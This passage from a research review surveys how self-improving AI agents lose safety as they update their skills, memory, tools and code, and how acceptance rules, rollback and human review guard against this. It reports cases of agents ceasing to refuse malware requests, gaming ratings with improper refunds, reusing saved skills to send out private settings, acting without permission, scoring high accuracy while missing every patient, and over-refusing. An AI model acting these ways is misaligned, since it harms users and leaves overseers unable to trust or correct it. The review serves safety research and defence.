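### Is the damage irreversible?

Shang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that deleting the source of an error doesn't remove its copies. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that contamination is "structurally irreversible" and that no later repair can return the agent to its earlier state. The model's weights never changed and the skills were only text, so restoring a saved copy of the round 3 library would bring the agent back to about 62%, apart from random variation.

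The same reasoning applies to the 5.6 points still missing after the researchers removed the eight skills and their descendants. Only the library differed from round 3, so the cleanup must have missed some harmful skills or removed some useful ones, unless the gap is partly due to chance.

Restoring the old library discards the 74 skills added since round 3, including the good ones. Someone also has to notice the decline and know which version to restore. The agent with checks ended 10 points above the unchecked agent's peak, so prevention looks better than rollback in this experiment.

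Saving earlier states is easy for an agent whose changes are all text or code. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its rulebook and programs in Git, so it can compare versions and restore a program that a later edit broke. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that logs every write and saves snapshots of the whole memory. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the system picks the version to restore. If training also changes the model's weights, the snapshot has to include them.

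A system can repair its memory more selectively if it records which stored items went into making each new one. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. When an item turns out to be wrong, the system withdraws everything derived from it, rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, and puts back into use only the rebuilt items that pass a check. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use. With complete records, this system leaves none, which follows from its design.

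But the system fails to restore much of the withdrawn material. On a benchmark of tool use, it restored 45% of the potentially repairable items after a correction and 22% after a deletion. On a second benchmark, it restored only 5% after a deletion, and trying every possible repair would have restored 5.5%. The records also have to be nearly complete. Removing 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected items in use, probably because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain. Removing 5% left 61.8% in use.

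Complete records may be less useful for skills than for summaries or saved tool results. Shang and colleagues' unchecked agent had its whole skill library in context, so a record of everything in context would list every earlier skill as a possible source of every later one. Deleting every skill that might derive from an early one would remove nearly everything written since. A narrower record would have to identify which skills influenced each new one. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), which uses recorded sources to rebuild summaries after a deletion, acknowledges that such records may not capture every influence.

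Replaying the later work can preserve more of it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must forget a piece of information, such as a preference the user has withdrawn. Their method returns to a checkpoint from before the information arrived, removes it, and regenerates the steps that followed. The resulting agent behaved indistinguishably from one restarted from scratch, and the method recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens. Deleting only the memory record didn't reduce leakage of the information at all. For a skill library, though, a faithful replay could mean repeating every task the agent had attempted with the bad skill, which may take more work than the original checks.

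### Accepting first and pruning later

Pruning works best when the agent collects good evidence about each skill along the way. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe TrackRL, which trains a small model while building its skill library. TrackRL adds a new skill unless it nearly duplicates one already in the library or one removed as harmful. Training already involves several attempts at each task, so TrackRL randomly includes each retrieved skill in some attempts and leaves it out of others. This lets it compare results with and without the skill without extra runs. It protects a new skill from removal until it has enough comparisons, and removes it as harmful only if even an optimistic estimate of its effect is below zero.

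On ALFWorld tasks in familiar settings, the trained agent succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a version that never removed skills and 61.7% for one that couldn't separate the effects of skills used together. Removals for proven harm were rare. Most removals happened because the library was full and the skill had shown no benefit, so the gain probably came more from clearing out useless skills than from catching harmful ones. Evidence also took time to build up. One skill that stayed had an estimated benefit of 7 points after 310 comparisons.

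Even a crude rule for deleting skills can improve an agent's results. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared three ways of managing skills in an agent that repeatedly attempts the same machine-learning task. Deleting any skill that the agent hadn't selected for five attempts in a row improved results by an average of 4.1% over keeping everything. Merging similar skills gained 2.2%, and turning successful skills into permanent instructions gained 3.0%. Deletion beat keeping everything with all three models on both benchmarks, though by as little as 1%. The rule doesn't require judging a skill's quality, but it would keep a harmful skill that the agent selects often. The agent in *SkillFlow* (2026) pruned more heavily, creating about 63 skills and ending with 11.

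Pruning stored records by quality requires an evaluator as reliable as one that checks records before they are stored. Xiong and colleagues deleted stored attempts that had tended to lead to poor results when the agent reused them. The deletions raised one agent's accuracy at detecting network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the evaluator compared outputs with the correct answers. When a language model judged the outputs instead, the deletions lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes marked useful records for deletion.

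### Why a check at entry isn't enough

A skill can pass a fair check and become a problem later. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 skills that its system had retired while training a model. Of these, 57.2% had earlier earned "stable" status, which required a success rate of at least 70% over enough uses. The researchers use the term "delayed obsolescence" for this pattern, in which a once-useful instruction can start to hinder the model as it improves. Some of the decline may instead be due to luck or harder tasks, which also affect the success rate. An agent with fixed weights avoids this problem, but its tools and tasks can still change.

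SELM, a system described by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, therefore keeps scoring skills after accepting them. Each skill has a confidence score, which a model raises or lowers by one after reading records of the agent's work, and a utility score, which tracks results on the tasks that used the skill:

new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average recent result.

The agent prefers to use skills with high utility. SELM retires a skill if its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence reaches zero, and puts it in a "graveyard" so that no new skill can take its name. The utility threshold is so low that a skill with a utility of 0.43 would fall below it only if every task that used it failed for five batches in a row. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, all three retirements came from low confidence. The graveyard blocks only the exact name, so the same bad advice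 can return under a different one.

SELM saves the best library found so far and returns that at the end. It also has an entry check, and accepts an update only if the score rises on a separate set of tasks. Across four benchmarks and three models, it beat the rival methods in most comparisons. The researchers removed parts of it on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, using Claude Opus 4.6:

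| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SELM | 56.5% |
| No graveyard | 50.4% |
| Utility ignored when choosing skills | 49.2% |
| No utility score | 46.3% |
| No entry check | 42.5% |

The model scored 44.3% without any skills. Maintenance clearly helped, but removing the entry check lowered the score the most, to slightly below 44.3%.

Skill-V, which gives each skill a checklist of observable behaviour, mainly repairs skills instead of retiring them. A new skill becomes available immediately, but a revision has to pass a fixed test. A program applies the old and new checklists to the same stored runs and compares their verdicts with the actual outcomes. The new checklist can't be wrong more often overall, reject a larger share of the successful runs, or have lower accuracy when successes and failures count equally. The revision must also preserve the skill's original purpose. In one case,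 a checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck, but a successful run contained such a pair. The accepted revision raised the limit to three.

Ma and colleagues report that Skill-V solved 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of WebShop tasks. Its ALFWorld library had about 200 entries, while another system, Skill1, stored up to 5,000 and scored 97.5%. Skill-V also trains the model, so part of its success doesn't depend on the library. With the same trained model, the agent solved 78.6% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, 89.0% with the starting library and 95.3% with the final one.

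In a separate training run without the test on stored runs, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions instead of 10. Nine of the 46 made at least one of the three measures worse, and the success rate was only 75.0%. But the test only measures whether a checklist predicts past outcomes, not whether the agent does better with the revised skill. Skill-V also can't delete anything. If a strategy is wrong from the start, the system can only restrict when the agent uses it.

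Retiring a skill can be a mistake too, so some systems make it reversible. EvoMoSkill keeps testing each specialist skill on a fixed set of tasks and compares the results with those from when the skill was accepted. If the results decline and stay down, it retires the skill but keeps it as an inactive draft that it can revise and test again. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) deals with skills that make an agent unsafe, and its method puts a suspect skill into a reversible quarantine before retiring it.

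## Whether a test of performance keeps the agent safe

A skill can be unsafe and still help an agent succeed, so a system that retires skills for poor results may never remove it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same thing can happen with a code edit. An agent checks a user's permission before every protected action. An edit then makes it remember the answer and check again only when the version number on the user's access token changes. The agent now does the same work with fewer checks and passes every test. Later, the service starts letting one user's permission depend on another's. If the second user withdraws permission, the version number on the first user's token stays the same, so the agent doesn't check again and continues without permission.

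### What a task score leaves out

Most task benchmarks contain no requests that the agent ought to refuse, so an agent that stops refusing loses no points. A program can pass its tests and still have a security hole, and an email can answer the question while revealing someone's medical details. When a safeguard takes time or money, as the permission check did, removing it can even raise the score.

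Testing on more tasks or using a stricter statistical rule doesn't check anything the score leaves out. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) summarize this as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". Success on one task is evidence that a change is useful there, but it doesn't permit the agent to apply the change elsewhere. The researchers add that usefulness and safety aren't necessarily opposed.

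### Misevolution by four routes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, made the first systematic study of the problem. They use the term misevolution for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful results. They looked at changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, which is the arrangement of its model calls. For three of the four, they measured how often the agent refused 160 requests to write malicious code:

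| What changed | System | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute-Zero, a model trains on coding problems it writes itself, and a program checks the answers. Four such models gave fewer safe replies to a set of 400 harmful requests, a drop of 4.5 to 7.8 points, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps, its safety declined gradually. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%.

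SE-Agent spent three rounds repairing software and wrote down the strategies that worked, with no change to its weights. With those notes in its prompt, it carried out 20.6% of requests for malicious code, compared with 0.6% without them.

In a second memory experiment, researchers gave seven models records of past cases and the feedback each had received. One medical agent, whose records showed good feedback for reassuring patients, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows how models respond to misleading feedback but not how often agents collect it.

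In another experiment, one agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated customer conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A safety test before round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

To test tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent wrote a tool for the first task and reused it in the second, where a weakness in the tool could do damage. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack archives, then use it on an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents carried out the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. There is no matching figure for agents that write new code for each task, so the result doesn't show how much of the risk comes from saving tools. The researchers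 also hid malicious code in public software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of these projects, or 69.0% when its prompt told it to look for safety problems.

The most direct evidence about acceptance rules comes from AFlow, which tried 20 revisions of a workflow. The researchers kept the one that scored highest on HumanEval, a set of harmless Python problems. This workflow generated three answers and chose one, favouring detailed solutions. That preference is sensible for ordinary problems, but when the request is for malware, the workflow picks the most complete malware, and the share of harmful requests the agent fulfilled rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

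Simple repairs only partly restored safety. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero recovered about three of the 4.5 points that one model had lost.

Later work supports the basic finding. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined when agents learned from harmless experience, mainly because records of carrying out tasks make an agent more likely to carry out others. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, tested personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools during ordinary work. Self-improvement usually raised task completion, but it also led to failures such as disclosing private information that a task didn't require. The researchers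 searched for tasks that would expose such failures and kept only safety tests that an agent without self-improvement had passed, so their results show that self-improvement can cause these failures, but not how common they are.

### Harm that returns in a new session

A bad request can also leave an agent with a skill that causes harm later. *Practice Makes Unsafe* calls this "skill misevolution". In its example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard set-up. Later, someone asks for the standard set-up on a fresh copy of the project, and the agent follows its saved skill and sends the new settings to the same address. The later request is harmless if the agent doesn't have the skill.

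To measure this, the researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates between three malicious tasks and three related ordinary ones until the agent has done nine of each. The agent updates its skills after every three tasks. The researchers then erase everything except the skill library and give the agent three more ordinary tasks in a new session. They compare the harm it does there with the harm done by an agent that went through the same sequence without saving skills.

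The test covered four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), each with five methods of writing skills, and Hermes also with its built-in method, for 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in a new session, and 15 did harm there. The rates depended heavily on the method. EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of the new tasks on every agent, AutoSkill in 15% to 29%, and SkillOpt in none. Agents that saved no skills did almost no harm.

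Measuring only performance on ordinary tasks would have missed much of this. Saving skills improved that performance in 15 combinations, but it also made agents complete more malicious tasks in 17. EvoSkill learns from failures, and its poor results may be partly because this experiment counted refusing a malicious request as a failure to be corrected. A task score that only records whether the user got what they asked for would also count such a refusal as a failure.

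Half the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, far more than most agents would encounter. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. But a few malicious tasks may be enough to raise the rate. In a separate test of two combinations, it was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average, so the sharp early rise is more informative than the exact figures.

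The paper's own defence, SafeEvolve, has a model mark the unsafe parts of each new skill, and a second model delete or narrow them. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks each one by its usefulness minus its risk. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a few ordinary tasks. The researchers compared both with other protections on OpenClaw:

| Protection | Harm in the new session | Ordinary tasks completed there |
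|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls as SafeEvolve, but judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper (safety skills and a separate monitor) | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differ by a single harmful outcome. SecureClaw also completed many more ordinary tasks, so fixed rules were at least as good a choice here. Judging skills only by their usefulness reduced harm by about three-quarters as much as SafeEvolve did, so a performance check offers some protection, but it left twice as many harmful outcomes as SafeEvolve.

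### A 95% score that missed every patient

A performance test can also hide a failure at the task it measures. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied a system at Massachusetts General Hospital that rewrites its own prompt to find symptoms in doctors' notes. The system worked on 200 notes for seven rounds, and the researchers checked each version on another 200.

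Only six of the 200 validation notes (3%) mentioned brain fog, a symptom of long COVID, so a program that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time. In one round, the system was 95% accurate but missed all six patients. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, swung between 0% and 100% from round to round, which the researchers call optimisation instability.

The F1 score reveals the problem because it combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, so it is zero if the system finds no true cases.

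| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first round | F1, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The paper describes a system that worked on whichever was below target, its sensitivity or its ability to rule out healthy patients, and overcorrected each time. Accuracy hid the collapse from anyone reading the results, but the system wasn't trying to maximise accuracy. The hospital group's plain-language account, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), suggests a more deliberate process, in which the system raised its scores by becoming more conservative.

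Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a guiding agent that told the system to change direction whenever results stopped improving. For brain fog, this raised the best F1 on the working notes to 0.47, but the F1 on the validation notes was zero. The other was a selector that let all seven rounds finish and returned the version with the best F1 on the working notes. They conclude that selecting afterwards is safer than intervening. But for all three symptoms the selector returned the first round's version, so it prevented the damage by discarding every later change. The comparison between the two remedies is also very uncertain because there were only six cases of brain fog.

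Safety failures are often rarer than brain fog was in these notes, so a developer needs to count them separately and test for them many times. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level takes about 300 relevant tests with no failures.

### Adding safety to the acceptance rule

One remedy is to make safety a condition of acceptance that no gain elsewhere can offset. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule of this kind. A candidate must meet three conditions:

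- At least one main objective improves by a set amount, δ, compared with the incumbent.
- No protected capability falls by more than a set tolerance, ε, compared with a fixed reference version.
- The candidate passes every mandatory check, such as a limit on which tools it may use.

The fixed reference stops small losses from adding up, as does the baseline that Hamm and Zhang recommend. Each time the developer replaces the reference, the total permitted loss can grow, and Lonkar's rule keeps track of that total.

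Safety depends partly on whether a check is mandatory or allows a tolerance. A tolerance of five points may be reasonable for speed, but for refusals it would let the agent fulfil one more harmful request in every 20. Lonkar recommends fixed, automatic checks where a violation is unacceptable, and would not rely on a trained classifier alone. But privacy rules that depend on context are hard to write as fixed checks, so some judgement is still needed.

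Lonkar hasn't tested the rule on a real agent, and it needs a lot of data. The rule relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the scores. Even with a perfect scorer and a single candidate that does exactly as well as the reference, showing that one capability fell by no more than five points would take about 2,400 fresh tasks. The rule also requires a separate sample for every candidate to check the scorer, because a new version's style may make the scorer less accurate.

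Other systems already limit regressions. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) accepts a candidate only if it gains enough on the current batch of tasks and doesn't lose too much on recent ones, and a separate judge checks that the new harness doesn't contain leaked answers. But it limits only losses in task accuracy, so it wouldn't detect that an agent had stopped refusing harmful requests. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a broader rule for robots, RegenHarness, which requires a change to preserve the safety requirements, pass regression checks, improve a measure chosen in advance and receive authorisation for release.

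People can review changes that are too important or unusual to leave to a test. Shao and colleagues recommend human review for any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety limits. A small edit can also need review. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that develops its own code, gives the example of switching to a different model provider. The switch may take one line, but it can change what the agent refuses, how easily outsiders can manipulate it and how much it costs. Review works only if people look closely, as they did when they read the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and found that a perfect score was false.

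### Testing again when the rules change

The agent that remembered permissions had passed a safety test, since its tests covered authorisation, but those tests became out of date when the service changed. To reproduce this, Zhang and colleagues had three models optimise programs for two authorisation tasks, producing 72 sequences of edits. Every version the system kept had passed the full set of tests. After four rounds, the researchers changed what permission depended on. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without permission. The original programs, which checked permission every time, still worked.

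A longer experiment used an archive and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. When the system chose programs by their old scores, it kept the same unsafe program running through the last of 100 rounds in 22 of 48 sequences, even though the archive also held a correct program in each of those 22. Running the new tests on the archived programs and choosing by those results removed all 22 failures on that set of tests.

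Detecting a failure doesn't stop it if the acceptance rule can only choose between the candidates and the current program. When all of them failed, a rule that kept the current program left an unsafe program running. Going back to the original program restored safety each time, but only because that program was still correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the fallback program under current conditions too, and pausing the agent if nothing passes.

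### An acceptance rule the agent can't edit

A safety condition does not work if the agent can rewrite it, and the cap on an agent's capacity had the same problem. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a system called Antahkarana that prevents the agent from changing the rule. The part that proposes policy changes can alter only items such as thresholds and blocked actions, and it cannot express a change to the code that evaluates it. The system may make its own policy stricter automatically, but a person has to approve any change that loosens it.

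For changes that improve the agent's abilities, the acceptance rule has to satisfy five invariants, conditions that must hold in every case:

1. It accepts a change only if there is a verified gain and the change has passed adversarial safety tests. A tie isn't enough.
2. The proposer can't edit the acceptance criteria.
3. The system can undo any accepted change in one step.
4. It accepts nothing on the basis of old tests alone.
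5. It measures the gain by checking answers externally, never by the model's stated confidence.

Soni wrote a simplified model of the rule with 72 possible inputs and used a program to check that five invariants held for every input. They did. The program also found the fault in each of five deliberately broken versions.

Within the simplified model, this check fully proves that the decision logic follows the five conditions, but it doesn't show that the inputs are true. If the safety tests overlook a privacy leak, the rule receives "passed" and accepts a harmful change while still following its conditions. The check also doesn't prove that the full program matches the model or that the agent has no other way to reach the acceptance code. The invariants also don't require the gain to be larger than chance would produce, so the rule could still accept useless changes, as the greedy rule does.

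In a test with a small real model, the rule accepted a strategy that raised the model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. This was a single run, and Soni designed both the system and its tests. The results also concern accuracy, so they provide little evidence that the agent stayed safe as it improved.

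### Overfitted safety tests and lost improvements

One objection to safety conditions is that a proposer can overfit safety tests too, for example by adding a rule against only the harmful requests it has seen. In Zhang and colleagues' archive experiment, all 48 programs chosen with current scores passed the updated tests, but six proved unsafe in independent tests that combined events in new ways. The programs may have overfitted the updated tests, or those tests may have missed such situations. Either way, developers need held-out tests for safety as well as performance.

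Safety scorers also make mistakes. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, three people labelled 450 runs, and the main AI judge missed 18 of the 180 that they considered harmful. An acceptance rule using that judge would let some harmful changes through no matter how strict its threshold was.

Strict checks also reject useful changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which safeguards cut the rate of harmful accepted changes from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Validation results agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards relied on weak evidence. Rejecting a change can also be unsafe if it leaves an obsolete rule in force.

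*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes an experiment by Ma and Wu with a simulated pushing task. A very cautious statistical rule accepted none of the proposed updates, and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, an agent that adopted every update learned better than an agent using either rule. Adopting every update makes sense in a simulation, where a bad update breaks nothing, but a physical robot that did so could injure someone before a later update corrected the mistake.

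A safety measure can also make an agent refuse too much. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that storing examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also made agents refuse harmless requests. Soni's policy rule carries a similar risk, since the system can tighten its limits on its own but needs a person to loosen them. Zhang and colleagues avoided rewarding such refusals by requiring a program to block forbidden actions and complete permitted ones.

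Programs could still improve under strict testing. In the main experiment, programs that had to pass the full set of tests in every round ended up fully correct and cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. This figure excludes the cost of the testing itself, which a developer would recover only if the agent ran for long enough.
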